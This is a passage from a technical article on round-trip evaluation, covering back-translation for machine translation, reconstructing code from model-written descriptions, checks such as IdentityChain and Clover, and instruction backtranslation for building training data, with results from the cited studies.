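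Even for whole systems, the method works best when the systems differ widely in quality. When Moon and colleagues kept only the top few systems for each language pair, the correlations generally fell towards zero or below. The correlation also depends on the backward translator. For English to German, $r$ with BERTScore ranged from 0.79 with a barely trained backward model to 0.96 with a commercial one. A backward translator can also restore what the forward step left out. For example, "Kim Jong Un" might become "Kim" and come back as "Kim Jong Un".

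A better similarity function reduces false alarms but doesn't prevent false passes. For example, suppose two systems translate the idiom "The exam was a piece of cake" into German.

| German translation | What a German reader understands | Back in English | Word overlap | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die Prüfung war ein Stück Kuchen | The exam was a slice of cake | The exam was a piece of cake | Perfect | Yes |
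| Die Prüfung war ein Kinderspiel | The exam was very easy | The exam was child's play | Partial | Yes |

If the program measures word overlap, the nonsensical translation scores higher than the good one, and if it compares meaning, the two score the same. No comparison of the English sentences could score the good translation higher, because the mistake is visible only in the German.

### Language models as translators

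Two benchmarks from 2026 use round trips to test large language models, and both have another language model compare the original English text with the English that comes back. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) introduces one of them, Lost in Translation. It sends 200 passages through eight chains of four languages, for example from English to Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Russian and back to English. Each passage starts with 100 points, and the judging model deducts 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A passage passes if it keeps at least 80 points.

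The researchers also ran direct round trips through seven languages with three models, each with and without extended reasoning, and compared the pass rates with ratings from LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.94. The correlation with the same ratings was −0.09 for a multilingual mathematics test and −0.26 for a multilingual knowledge test.

With six entries, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings were identical except for one swap between neighbours. A match at least this good would occur by chance about once in 120 tries, so the result is probably not an accident, but six entries from three model families are a small sample. LMArena users also vote on answers to all kinds of requests, so the result is evidence that round trips track which models people like to use in other languages, and only indirect evidence about translation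 quality.

Skorobogat and colleagues also tested 60 sentences chosen to be hard to translate, including idioms and words with several meanings. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the main benchmark, which they take as evidence that the old objections no longer matter much. But this compares one set of round-trip scores with another, and the same bad translations could score well in both. They add that when an intermediate translation is awkward or too literal, strong models often keep the awkwardness instead of correcting it, which helps expose clumsy phrasing. But translating "ein Stück Kuchen" literally restores the English idiom, which hides the bad translation.

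Idioms had the lowest pass rate of the five kinds of difficult sentence, at 35%. They should have been among the easiest if models usually translated them word for word and back, so this is the better evidence that models usually don't. A chain of four languages makes a false pass from literal translation less likely than an ordinary round trip through one language does, because every step has to stay literal.

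*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models on 100 English sentences and 29 languages, using one language at a time. The same model translated each sentence out of English and, in a separate request, back. Three small language models then scored, from 1 to 5, how much of the meaning survived. These judges had a written statement of what each difficult sentence meant and could give full marks to an idiom that came back in plain words, so "child's play" would not count as an error.

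To check the model judges, three professional annotators scored 300 of the round trips. The average human and model scores correlated at 0.78, and the models agreed with one another more closely than the annotators did. This is good evidence that the models can compare two English sentences. But the annotators also compared the English sentences, so their agreement with the models doesn't show that the translations in between were good.

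There are signs that the scores measure something real. Models preserved more meaning in languages that make up a larger share of the web text commonly used for training, with a correlation of 0.86 between the score and the logarithm of that share. However, the scores may not reflect grammatical quality. In another part of the benchmark, Burkert and colleagues asked the same models to spot grammatical errors in sentences that linguists had written to be difficult. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and models tended to accept faulty sentences. This doesn't prove that the models make such errors in their own writing, but a model that wrote ungrammatical Finnish, for example, would probably not lose round-trip points for it.

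Neither benchmark had bilingual readers rate the intermediate translations, so neither can show whether a language model's round-trip score for a single sentence reflects the quality of that translation. The sentence-level figures from Moon and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues come from older systems, and may understate how well round trips measure quality with better translators and judges.

### Checking questionnaires and test questions

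People who translate questionnaires can't rely on averages, because one badly translated question can spoil the answers to it. In *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), Behr studied the records of the back-translation check for the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When other people compared the original questions with the back-translations again, they did not consistently find the same faults as the official check, so the outcome depended partly on who made the comparison.

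Behr also compared the results with native speakers' direct checks of the translations. Back-translation found some real problems, but it also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many other problems. The missed problems are more serious, because a mistranslated question then goes out to respondents, while a false alarm takes up some of the translators' time. The check missed these problems even though the translators were people, not software as in Somers's work, so better translation alone doesn't make it safe.

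Builders of multilingual tests for language models now use back-translation for a similar purpose. *XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models follow instructions in six languages. Li and colleagues selected 93 English instructions from existing test sets and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to add constraints, which produced 465 harder instructions. GPT-4o also broke each instruction into requirements, phrased as yes-or-no questions for a judge, such as "Is each section limited to 2 sentences?" Google Translate translated the instructions into Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Li and colleagues then used GPT-4o and back-translations from Google Translate to check that each requirement still matched the English, and found inconsistencies in 0.29% of the requirements.

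This is a good use of the method because the check looks for specific content, such as the limit of two sentences. It is less useful for judging whether a Swahili speaker would find the instruction natural or clear. Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model, met 90.5% of the requirements in English but only 40.9% in Swahili. GPT-4o met 93.6% in English and 90.8% in Swahili, so the Swahili instructions must have conveyed most of what was asked. But a strong model may understand stilted Swahili that confuses a weaker one. A back-translation can't show how much of Qwen's drop came from the wording, but having a Swahili speaker read a sample of the instructions could.

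## Does rebuilding code from its description measure what a model can do?

Testing how well models rebuild code from their own descriptions ranks them in much the same order as ordinary coding tests. The test is weaker evidence about any one description or program, because a capable model can fill the gaps in a poor description and can repeat its own mistakes.

### Describe, delete, rebuild

Allamanis and colleagues call their version of the check *round-trip correctness*. It runs as follows:

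1. Choose a passage of 32 to 384 characters from a program that has unit tests.
2. Show the model the passage and the code around it, and ask for a description of at most 128 characters.
3. Delete the passage and put the description in its place, as a "to do" comment.
4. Ask the model to write the missing code.
5. Score the new code with the program's unit tests.

The length cap is an *information bottleneck*, a limit on what passes from the forward step to the backward step. It keeps wordy models from gaining an advantage and makes it harder to copy the code into the description, although a passage shorter than 128 characters would still fit. The researchers also discarded about 40% of the sampled passages because deleting them changed no test result, so a model could have passed by writing nothing.

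One of their examples is a passage from a Python function that skips items it has seen recently. Once the function's list of recent items is full, the passage lowers the count for the oldest item. Gemini Pro, a Google model, described the passage three times. The first description left out the condition that the list must be full, the second included it, and the third was wrong. Only the code rebuilt from the second description passed the tests, so the passage scored 1/3. Even that description contained an ambiguous phrase, "discard the oldest element". The rebuilt code removed the item from the list, whereas the original only reads it. The tests still passed because a full list of this kind drops its oldest item when a new one arrives.

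### How much did the description help?

Sometimes the backward step doesn't need a description. A model that sees an empty function called "is_palindrome" can guess what belongs inside. Allamanis and colleagues therefore repeat the backward step with an uninformative comment, $\epsilon$, which reads "TODO: Implement." The *forward lift* is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{lift}(x) = \text{score}(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim M^{-1}(\epsilon)}\big[\text{sim}(x, \hat{x})\big]$$

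The table shows their results on HumanEval, the set of introductory exercises. The ordinary pass rate is the share of exercises a model solves from a human-written description.

| Model | Ordinary pass rate | Round-trip score | Score without a description | Forward lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | 8.5% | −0.2 |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 3.3 |
| PaLM 2-S\* | 37.6% | 18.3% | 8.5% | 9.8 |
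| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 15.2% | 3.7 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3% | 31.7% | 11.0% | 20.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 15.2% | 19.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 9.8% | 30.4 |

PaLM 2-S\* and Gemini Nano 2 have almost the same round-trip score, but descriptions account for more than half of the first model's score and only a fifth of the second's. A lift near zero could mean that the descriptions were useless or that the code was so easy to guess that no description could have helped. A negative lift suggests that the descriptions misled the backward step, but the −0.2 for PaLM 2-S is too small to show that, since the round-trip scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points across ten repetitions of the experiment.

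They then tested real software, using 5,961 passages from 58 projects after dropping projects with too few usable passages. The average lift was 7.0 points for Gemini Nano 2 and 21.5 for Gemini Pro, both higher than on HumanEval, where function names already reveal much about the code. Scores varied widely between projects, which an introductory benchmark would not have shown. Both models did well on a collection of textbook algorithms and badly on jedi, a tool that analyses Python code.

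### Exact match or overlap?

For code editing, Allamanis and colleagues had no unit tests, so the result depended on which similarity function they used. They took 1,000 edits that programmers had made in response to reviewers' comments. The model saw the code before and after each edit and described the change. In the backward step, a model was given the old code and the description and had to make the same edit.

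| Similarity function | Gemini Nano 2 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 5.2% | 12.9% |
| BLEU | 72.3% | 73.7% |
| ROUGE | 81.4% | 82.3% |

By exact match, Gemini Pro scored about two and a half times as high as Gemini Nano 2. By BLEU or ROUGE, which both measure overlapping text, the two models scored nearly the same, and both scored well. Most edits change only a few lines, so the old code already overlaps heavily with the new code, and a model that returned it unchanged would score well on these measures. By exact match, a model given only the uninformative description "Edit." produced the right edit less than 1% of the time, so nearly all of the score came from the models' descriptions.

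Exact match has the opposite fault, because it rejects an edit that does the same thing in different words. The low percentages therefore reflect both real failures and wrongly rejected edits, in unknown proportions.

The human comments were also an unreliable reference for judging the descriptions. In one case a programmer had replaced "localhost" with the address "127.0.0.1", but the reviewer's comment was about checking whether another program had finished. All three of Gemini Pro's descriptions mentioned the address and led back to the exact edit, yet they scored about 2 out of 100 for overlap with the comment. Over the whole set, though, the reviewers' comments led to the exact edit more often than the models' own descriptions did, 19.4% of the time against 12.9% for Gemini Pro.

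### From ranking models to judging answers

The main evidence for round-trip correctness is its correlation with ordinary pass rates. $r$ is 0.96 both over the seven models in the HumanEval table and on ARCADE, a set of data-science exercises. Model size alone doesn't explain the correlation, because the three PaLM 2 models have the same number of parameters and still fall in the expected order.

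Seven models from 2023 and early 2024 are a small sample. The usual 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.75 to 0.99, and it assumes that the models are independent, which the three versions of PaLM 2 are not. The round-trip scores correlate with the ordinary pass rate, which measures how well a model writes code from a description, the backward step of this round trip. So the correlation supports the round-trip score as a measure of code writing, but it doesn't show that the descriptions were good. The forward lift is better evidence about the descriptions, although Allamanis and colleagues call it a weak measure.

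Even a perfect correlation across models would not make the check reliable for a single answer. Suppose that good descriptions pass 60% of the time and bad ones 20%, whichever model wrote them. A model with 80% good descriptions then scores 52%, and a model with 40% good descriptions scores 36%. The score rises linearly with the share of good descriptions, so $r$ is exactly 1. But two thirds of the stronger model's failed descriptions are good.

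Min, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the single-answer case directly. GPT-3.5 wrote programs, described them, and rebuilt them from the descriptions. A person judged whether each description matched its program, and the researchers compared this judgment with the share of tests on which the original and rebuilt programs gave the same output. The correlation was 0.46 over all the problems and 0.50 over those where the original program was correct. This was higher than for any other automatic measure they tried (BERTScore reached 0.38), but far below 0.96.

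### Consistent and wrong

Min and colleagues built a test called IdentityChain. A model writes a program from a request, describes the program, and writes a new program from the description, repeating the last two steps for up to five round trips. Each new program must give the same test outputs as the one before, including any wrong outputs and error messages. After the first step, the researchers renamed every function "func" so the model could not infer its purpose from its name.

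Every model became less consistent as the relay went on, mostly within the first three steps. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had similar pass rates on an extended version of HumanEval (74.8% and 71.8%), but GPT-4 stayed consistent through five steps on 76.1% of the problems and GPT-3.5 on only 50.3%. One recurring fault in the broken chains was that models described what a program does when a condition holds but left out what it does otherwise.

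Min and colleagues conclude that consistency is a different quality from accuracy, while Allamanis and colleagues cite the correlation they found as evidence that the two go together. The data conflict less than the conclusions. Across all the models that Min and colleagues tested on HumanEval, pass rate and one-step consistency correlate at about 0.94. The two qualities diverge mainly in individual programs, and also in some pairs of models.

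A model can stay consistent by "preserving the same error", as Min and colleagues put it. They report the share of chains that stayed consistent and the share that both started from a correct program and stayed consistent. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share that stayed consistent after starting from a wrong program.

| GPT-4 on | First program correct | Correct programs that stayed consistent | Wrong programs that stayed consistent | Chance that a consistent program is correct |
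|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (extended) | 74.8% | 85% | 49% | 84% |
| MBPP | 72.8% | 86% | 73% | 76% |

The fourth column is $w$ from the bookkeeper's calculation, the share of wrong outputs that pass. On MBPP it is so high that five successful round trips raise the chance that the program is correct only from 73% to 76%. MBPP has about three tests per problem, compared with more than sixteen in the extended HumanEval, so some of these programs may have differed in ways the tests missed. But a high $w$ is to be expected, because the chain never returns to the user's request after the first step, and a faithful description of a wrong program leads back to the same wrong program.

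### Adding a third account of the program

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) tries to catch such errors by requiring agreement among the code, a comment in plain English, and formal annotations, which state mathematically what must be true before and after the program runs. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the annotations state that the result is one of the items and is at least as large as every item. The programs are in Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier can prove that code satisfies its annotations.

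The proof alone is not enough, because the annotations can be too weak. If they require only that the result be at least as large as every item, they accept both the correct code and code that returns a number far larger than any item. Clover therefore adds five reconstructions. GPT-4 rebuilds the code from the annotations, the code from the comment, the annotations from the comment, the comment from the code, and the comment from the annotations. A program passes only if the proof succeeds and every reconstruction matches its original.

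The researchers wrote 60 textbook programs and made four faulty versions of each, all of which the Dafny verifier accepts. The table shows the results when each check had ten chances to succeed.

| What is wrong | Caught by the best single check | Caught by all six together |
|---|---|---|
| The comment | 54 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| The annotations | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Comment and annotations, in the same way | 43 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
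| Code and annotations, in the same way | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

Clover accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs, or 45 when it tried each check only once. It rejected the others mostly because GPT-4's reconstructions were imprecise or not valid Dafny.

Some of the single reconstructions were poor at exposing faults. When the annotations were too weak, rebuilding the code from them exposed the fault in only 16 of 60 cases, probably because GPT-4 guessed the intended function from a partial specification. Rebuilding the annotations from the comment exposed the fault in all 60. That check uses the Dafny verifier, rather than a language model, to decide whether the two sets of annotations are equivalent. When GPT-4 compared comments, it was lenient and often overlooked missing information.

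Sun and colleagues wrote these faults by hand, but they also tried Clover on GPT-4's own mistakes. GPT-4 made 20 attempts for each of the 60 comments to write the code and annotations, and got at least one right for 41 comments. Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 of those 41 and never accepted a wrong one. It also rejected nine of 33 suitable programs from an outside collection, and six of those nine contained real errors that people had overlooked.

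The Clover paper leaves out the case in which all three parts are wrong in the same way, on the grounds that such a program is either nonsense or a correct solution to a different problem. That is fair if the user wrote the comment, because the comment then ties the program to the request. But if a model misread the request and then wrote all three parts, the program correctly solves the wrong problem, and Clover will probably accept it.

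Models have since become much better at Dafny. *DafnyProver*, a 2026 system that repairs its programs using the verifier's feedback, reaches 92.7% verification success on DafnyBench, so invalid Dafny should now cause far fewer false alarms. But the verifier still checks the code against the annotations and does not check whether the annotations match what the user wanted.

Engineers who use round trips inside larger systems make a similar distinction. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) treats a small round-trip difference as a sign of internal consistency only, and relies on independent checks for correctness. *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries* (2026) uses round trips as a first filter when translating programs from Go to Rust. A model writes converters that carry values between the two languages, and every value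 must return unchanged before the system tests whether the two programs behave alike. The system checks the Go half first, so if the full trip then fails, it regenerates only the Rust half.

### A backward step that repairs

Round trips can also improve the code. In *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues (2024) had a model write English descriptions of programs with known bugs, then write the code again from those descriptions. The prompts never mentioned a bug. GPT-4 produced code that passed all the tests for 100 of 164 short Java functions adapted from HumanEval. After checking by hand, the researchers judged 97 of these fixes correct.

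They attribute this to *regression toward the mean*. Models learn from huge amounts of code in which the common patterns are mostly correct. Each translation pulls unusual passages towards those patterns, and a bug is often the unusual part.

This weakens the round trip as a check. Suppose the original function is correct and the description gets one condition wrong. If the backward step replaces the odd condition with the usual one, the tests pass and the faulty description gets a perfect score. Forward lift doesn't remove the problem, because the nearly correct description scores high while the uninformative comment scores low, so the description gets credit for the repair. If the original function is buggy, a description of what it should do can lead to working code even though it misdescribes the program the model was given.

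The figure of 100 out of 164 overstates how often a single round trip repairs a bug, because Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues generated five descriptions per bug and five programs from each description, then counted the bug as fixed if any of the 25 programs passed. The functions were also short, had well-known purposes, and kept their original signatures.

Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, got nearly the opposite result. Mutation testing finds gaps in a set of tests by making faulty copies of a program, called *mutants*. If a mutant behaves the same as the original on every test, the tests don't cover what changed. Traditional tools make mutants with small fixed changes, such as swapping a plus for a minus. Hamidi and colleagues instead had GPT-4o-mini describe a function and rebuild it from the description, then used the imperfect copies as mutants.

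One study generated ten mutants, versions rebuilt from a description, for each of 40 buggy functions from five real Python projects. Only 2% of the versions rebuilt from a detailed description were indistinguishable from the original in the tests, and only 0.25% of those rebuilt from a broad description. About 30% of the rebuilt versions crashed, and most of the others ran but behaved differently. One function, for example, adds a space at the start of a comment unless the comment begins with a space or one of certain punctuation marks. The description mentioned punctuation but didn't list the marks, and the rebuilt version used different ones.

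In a simulation of a programmer who adds tests until the mutants are caught, the first four tests written for round-trip mutants exposed about 4.3 times as many real faults as the first four written for traditional mutants. Over the first 30 tests, the ratio was about 1.7. Beyond roughly 42 tests, the traditional mutants did better, and their tests eventually exposed 74.5% of the faults, compared with 44.6% for the round-trip mutants. Many round-trip mutants fail the same tests, so the programmer soon runs out of mutants that need a new test.

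The same tendency to produce typical code may explain the results of both studies. The typical version of a textbook function is usually the right one, so the round trip corrects errors. In a real project, the right version often depends on a local convention, such as a list of punctuation marks, which the round trip removes. Hamidi and colleagues also note that functions in real projects depend on other code that may not be available in the backward step. A round-trip score is therefore likely to be too high for descriptions of familiar code and too low for descriptions of specialised code.

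### When there is only one right answer

Compression doesn't allow such guesses. In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) gave 15 open models the code for four compression methods and asked them to compress and decompress 250 short texts by working through the code without running it. The simplest method, run-length encoding, turns "aaab" into "a three times, b once". Each text has exactly one correct compressed form, which ordinary software can compute, so the researchers could grade the compressed text as well as the reconstruction.

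QwQ-32B, the strongest model, compressed 57.6% of the texts correctly with run-length encoding in at least one of five attempts, and decompressed 53.2%. With arithmetic coding, which turns a whole text into a single fraction, it compressed 27.6% and decompressed 2.3%. Huffman coding gives common characters shorter codes. No model compressed any text correctly with it when given the code for compressing, although QwQ-32B could decompress 7.9%. Training QwQ-32B on worked examples raised its score for compressing with arithmetic coding to 78.6%, but its score for decompressing to only 30.8%. Asking models to criticise and revise their answers helped a little in the first round and hardly at all after that.

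Maveli and colleagues found that models often succeed in each direction but still fail the round trip, which they take as evidence that a model understands the two directions inconsistently. Some of these failures don't require that explanation, because two independent steps that succeed 57.6% and 53.2% of the time would both succeed on only 31% of texts. The uneven results for arithmetic coding are better evidence that a model can follow a procedure one way without being able to reverse it. The models had at most 33 billion parameters and were far behind the leading models of 2026, so their absolute scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

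### Comparing two programs instead

A tester who wants to know whether a program is right can also drop the description, ask for the program twice, and compare the results. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define a model's *incoherence* on a task, $I$, as the probability that two programs it writes for that task give different outputs on a typical input. Let $E$ be the probability that one such program gives the wrong output. If two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the chance of disagreement can't exceed the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is:

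$$I \le E + E = 2E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E \ge \frac{I}{2}$$

If 30% of comparisons disagree, the error rate is at least 15%. This assumes that every input has one correct output, in which case the method never raises a false alarm. The disagreement rate doesn't put an upper limit on the error rate, because a model that makes the same mistake every time has a disagreement rate of zero.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement among the programs exposed 66% of the tasks with errors on HumanEval and 69% on MBPP. Where the programs never disagreed, the average error was 5% on HumanEval and 19% on MBPP, compared with 11% and 30% over all tasks. With GPT-4o on MBPP, increasing the number of programs from 10 to 50 raised the detection rate from 72% to 81% and the cost from about $9 to $44.

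Incoherence is also better at ranking models than at predicting errors on single tasks. It ranked the 16 models in nearly the same order as a correct answer key would, with rank correlations of 0.94 on HumanEval and 0.92 on MBPP. For single tasks, the correlation between incoherence and error averaged only 0.69 on HumanEval and 0.56 on MBPP.

A similar bound holds for round trips, but it is harder to use. Since either step can cause a failure, the share of bad descriptions is at least the failure rate minus the rate at which the backward step fails on good descriptions. If 40% of trips fail and the backward step fails on 10% of good descriptions, at least 30% of the descriptions are bad. The tester needs only the rate of disagreement to use the incoherence bound, because both programs come from the same step. For a round trip, the tester must also know how often the backward step fails on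 good descriptions, and measuring that rate requires a set of descriptions that someone has already checked.

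## Can the request be recovered from the answer?

The request can often be recovered from the answer. Recovery may be perfect even when the answer is wrong, and it may be hard to infer much of the request from a correct answer. In instruction recovery, a match between the inferred request and the real one is therefore good evidence that the output is on topic but weak evidence that it is correct.

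### Sydney and Canberra

Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Answer | Likely inferred request | Recovered? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Sydney. | What is the capital of Australia? | Yes | No |
| Canberra. | Name a city in Australia. | Barely | Yes |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | What is the capital of Australia? | Yes | Yes |
| The capital of Austria is Vienna. | What is the capital of Austria? | No | No |

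The check catches an answer that misreads the question, but it misses "The capital of Australia is Sydney", which repeats the whole question and gets only the final word wrong. Even a backward model that knows the capital is Canberra will infer the right question from that sentence, because it is plainly the question someone was trying to answer. The backward model may also guess the right question from the one-word answer "Canberra", but "Where does Australia's parliament sit?" fits that answer just as well.

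Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because the Sydney answer has a high forward lift. Without that answer, the backward model could not recover the question. A length cap helps more. If both answers had to be a single word, "Sydney" would probably suggest a question about the opera house or Australia's largest city, and "Canberra" would be the better clue.

### Requests that leave no trace

Suppose a landlord asks a model for an advertisement for a flat and adds "do not mention the price", and the model obeys. A backward model reading the advertisement will probably infer "write an advertisement for a two-bedroom flat", which omits the instruction about the price, so the first model gets a low score even though it did what was asked.

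A better backward model would not solve this. Suppose one landlord in a hundred forbids mentioning the price, and 60% of advertisements leave it out even when nobody has forbidden it. The probability that this landlord did so is then:

$$P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{no price}) = \frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.6} \approx 0.017$$

The missing price raises the probability from 1% to only 1.7%, so the best guess is still that the landlord never mentioned the price. If the model disobeys and includes the price, the backward model won't infer the prohibition either. The inferred request may be much the same in both cases, in which case comparing it with the original can't show whether the model obeyed.

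An instruction is easier to recover when it makes the output more unusual. "Begin every sentence with B" is easy to recover, but "keep it under 500 words" is nearly impossible to recover from an 80-word answer.

Outputs can also do more than the user asked. If the user asks for Australia's capital and gets three paragraphs on the history of Canberra, the backward model will probably infer "tell me about Canberra", and the output will deserve its low score. A small addition is less likely to lower the score, because the backward model infers the request from the main purpose of the text and can ignore a stray sentence.

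### Writing requests for texts that already exist

The main use of instruction recovery so far has been to make training data. To train a model to follow instructions, developers need many requests paired with good answers. The web is full of passages that would be good answers to something, but the requests are missing. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, had a model write them. The researchers, who worked mainly at Meta, proceeded as follows:

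1. Take 3,200 requests and answers written by people. Train a backward model to write the request from the answer, and a forward model to write the answer from the request.
2. Have the backward model write a request for each of 502,133 passages from the web.
3. Have the forward model rate each pair from 1 to 5 as an example of how an assistant should respond.
4. Keep the pairs that score at least 4.5, and train a better forward model on them and the original 3,200.
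5. Have the better model rate all the pairs again, and train the final model on the new selection.

The second selection contained 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the total. These passages never had a real request to compare with the inferred one, so the rating takes the place of that comparison.

Some of the inferred requests are straightforward. From a passage about Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts, the backward model produced "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." Others require some invention. For a passage describing a sports coaching business for people with disabilities, the model made up a business owner who wants to know what to put in a leaflet for parents, which is a possible request but one that nobody had made.

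Li and colleagues tested the filter by training versions of LLaMA, Meta's open model, on growing amounts of data and measuring how often GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The models improved steadily with more filtered data but did not improve with more unfiltered data. The final version with 65 billion parameters won 83.7% of comparisons, while Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 examples from the same human-written collection, won 71.8%.

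The filter was useful despite being inaccurate. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and judged 20% of them to be of high quality. Of the pairs that the second-round rater selected, 52% were good, and it found 44% of all the good ones. GPT-4 was a far better rater: 88% of the pairs it selected were good, and it found 92% of the good ones. Raising the share of good examples from 20% to about half is a large gain for training data, where a model can learn from the general pattern. But a rater that is wrong about half of what it approves is little help in judging a single answer.

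The rating instructions are also relevant to the Sydney problem because they give the lowest score to an answer whose opening sentence repeats the question, which discourages the easiest way to make a request recoverable. Answers score higher if they are complete, relevant and show expert knowledge, but no instruction directly requires the rater to check whether the claims are true. One of the paper's examples of an improved answer is wrong. In the example, a man jogs twice around a three-mile course in a total of 45 minutes, so his speed is 8 miles per hour. The model trained only on the 3,200 human examples counted one lap and answered 4. The model trained on the added data counted both laps but answered 13.33.

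### Rewriting the answers as well

Filtering discards passages that don't suit their requests. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) also had a model rewrite passages to suit their requests better. They took web texts from the open Dolma collection, inferred and rated requests in the same way, and then asked Llama-2-70B-chat, a model already trained as an assistant, to improve each text as an answer to its request. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting 70-billion-parameter models to text-davinci-003 on 805 test questions.

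| Training data | Pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier data from Li and colleagues, filtered | 41,800 | 88.2% |
| Dolma, filtered | 51,200 | 87.4% |
| Dolma, rewritten | 51,200 | 90.5% |
| Dolma, filtered and rewritten | 51,200 | 91.7% |
| Dolma, filtered and rewritten | 25,600 | 90.2% |
| Dolma requests, filtered, with answers written from scratch | 25,600 | 87.6% |

Rewriting alone helped more than filtering alone, and doing both helped most, although with 805 questions a difference of about one point could be chance. The last two rows compare using the web text with having Llama-2-70B-chat answer from its own knowledge, which gave a win rate 2.6 points lower. The web text therefore seems to supply information or variety that the model would not have produced by itself.

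Rewriting brings back a forward step. The backward model produces a request from a text, and the rewriting model then answers that request with access to the original text. The new answer isn't meant to match the original, so this process doesn't compare the two.

### Training questions and answers on each other

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle-Instruct*, removed the human-written examples and made reconstruction the training goal. Their rule for sorting raw text is very simple: a paragraph with a question mark is a question, and any other paragraph is an answer. A model tidies both kinds into standard form. Two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, then train each other in a loop:

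1. The forward model answers the real questions.
2. The backward model learns to recover each real question from the forward model's answer.
3. The backward model writes questions for the real answers.
4. The forward model learns to recover each real answer from the backward model's question.

In the second step, the backward model minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(q_i \mid \hat{a}_i)$$

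where $q_i$ is a real question and $\hat{a}_i$ is the generated answer. The value is low when the backward model gives the real question a high probability. The fourth step uses the same formula with questions and answers swapped. Each model thus learns to produce real text, even though its input may be poor.

This arrangement does little to encourage the forward model to repeat the question in its answer. Repetition would make the question easier to recover, but the second step changes only the backward model and does not reward the forward model when recovery succeeds. That protection is lost when training uses the reconstruction score to reward the model that wrote the answer, as it does for some search agents.

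After training, an optional filter runs each generated text through the opposite model and drops the 5% of pairs with the worst reconstructions. The table gives average scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, after training on two collections of questions and answers.

| Training | Alpaca-GPT4 | Dolly-15k |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| Back-translation from human or GPT-4 examples, best version | 50.8 | 48.0 |
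| Cycle-Instruct | 53.2 | 51.1 |
| Cycle-Instruct with the filter | 54.2 | 51.0 |
| All the real pairs | 55.0 | 53.5 |

The loop did better than back-translation that started from 5% to 20% of the real pairs, and came close to training on all of them. The filter helped on one collection and made no real difference on the other, so most of the benefit came from the training loop. Shen and colleagues built both collections by hiding one half of each existing pair, so every text was already a clean question or answer. Ordinary web pages are messier, and the question-mark rule would sort many of their paragraphs badly.

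### Turning the request into a test

Instruction recovery is a better check when the intermediate output is a test program, because the program can show even what an instruction prohibits. *Self-Play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in AutoIF, a system that produces training data for following precise instructions such as "Keep your response under 20 characters in length". A model writes a short program that checks whether a response obeys the instruction, along with test cases for the program. The system discards programs that don't run or that fail half or more of the test cases. The model then translates each remaining program back into an instruction. A separate classifier labels the original instruction as implying the new one, contradicting it or doing neither, and the system drops any original instruction that contradicts the new one.

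The instruction "Do not mention the price" could be recovered from a program that rejects any text containing a price, but not from the finished advertisement, which contains no sign of the prohibition. Once the program is correct, it can also test real responses directly, without anyone having to infer the instruction from them.

The back-translation helps only a little. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model, with and without each part of the system. Leaving out the back-translation lowered the share of prompts the model followed on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, by 0.8 points from 46.6%, or about four of the test's roughly 540 prompts. The share of single instructions it followed, which gives credit for prompts followed only in part, fell by 1.7 points from 57.9%. The score on FollowBench, a test with more open-ended instructions, fell by 0.7 points. Removing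 either of the other two quality checks lowered all three scores more, and removing every check lowered them by 2.2, 3.8 and 2.6 points.

The comparison can also pass a program that checks too little, much as a verifier can pass weak annotations. Suppose the instruction is "write three sentences, each beginning with B", and the program checks only the first letters. It translates back to "begin each sentence with B", which the original instruction implies, so the classifier should not reject it. Dong and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from handwritten instructions with a single constraint each, which leaves less for a program to omit.

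### Rebuilding a mathematics problem

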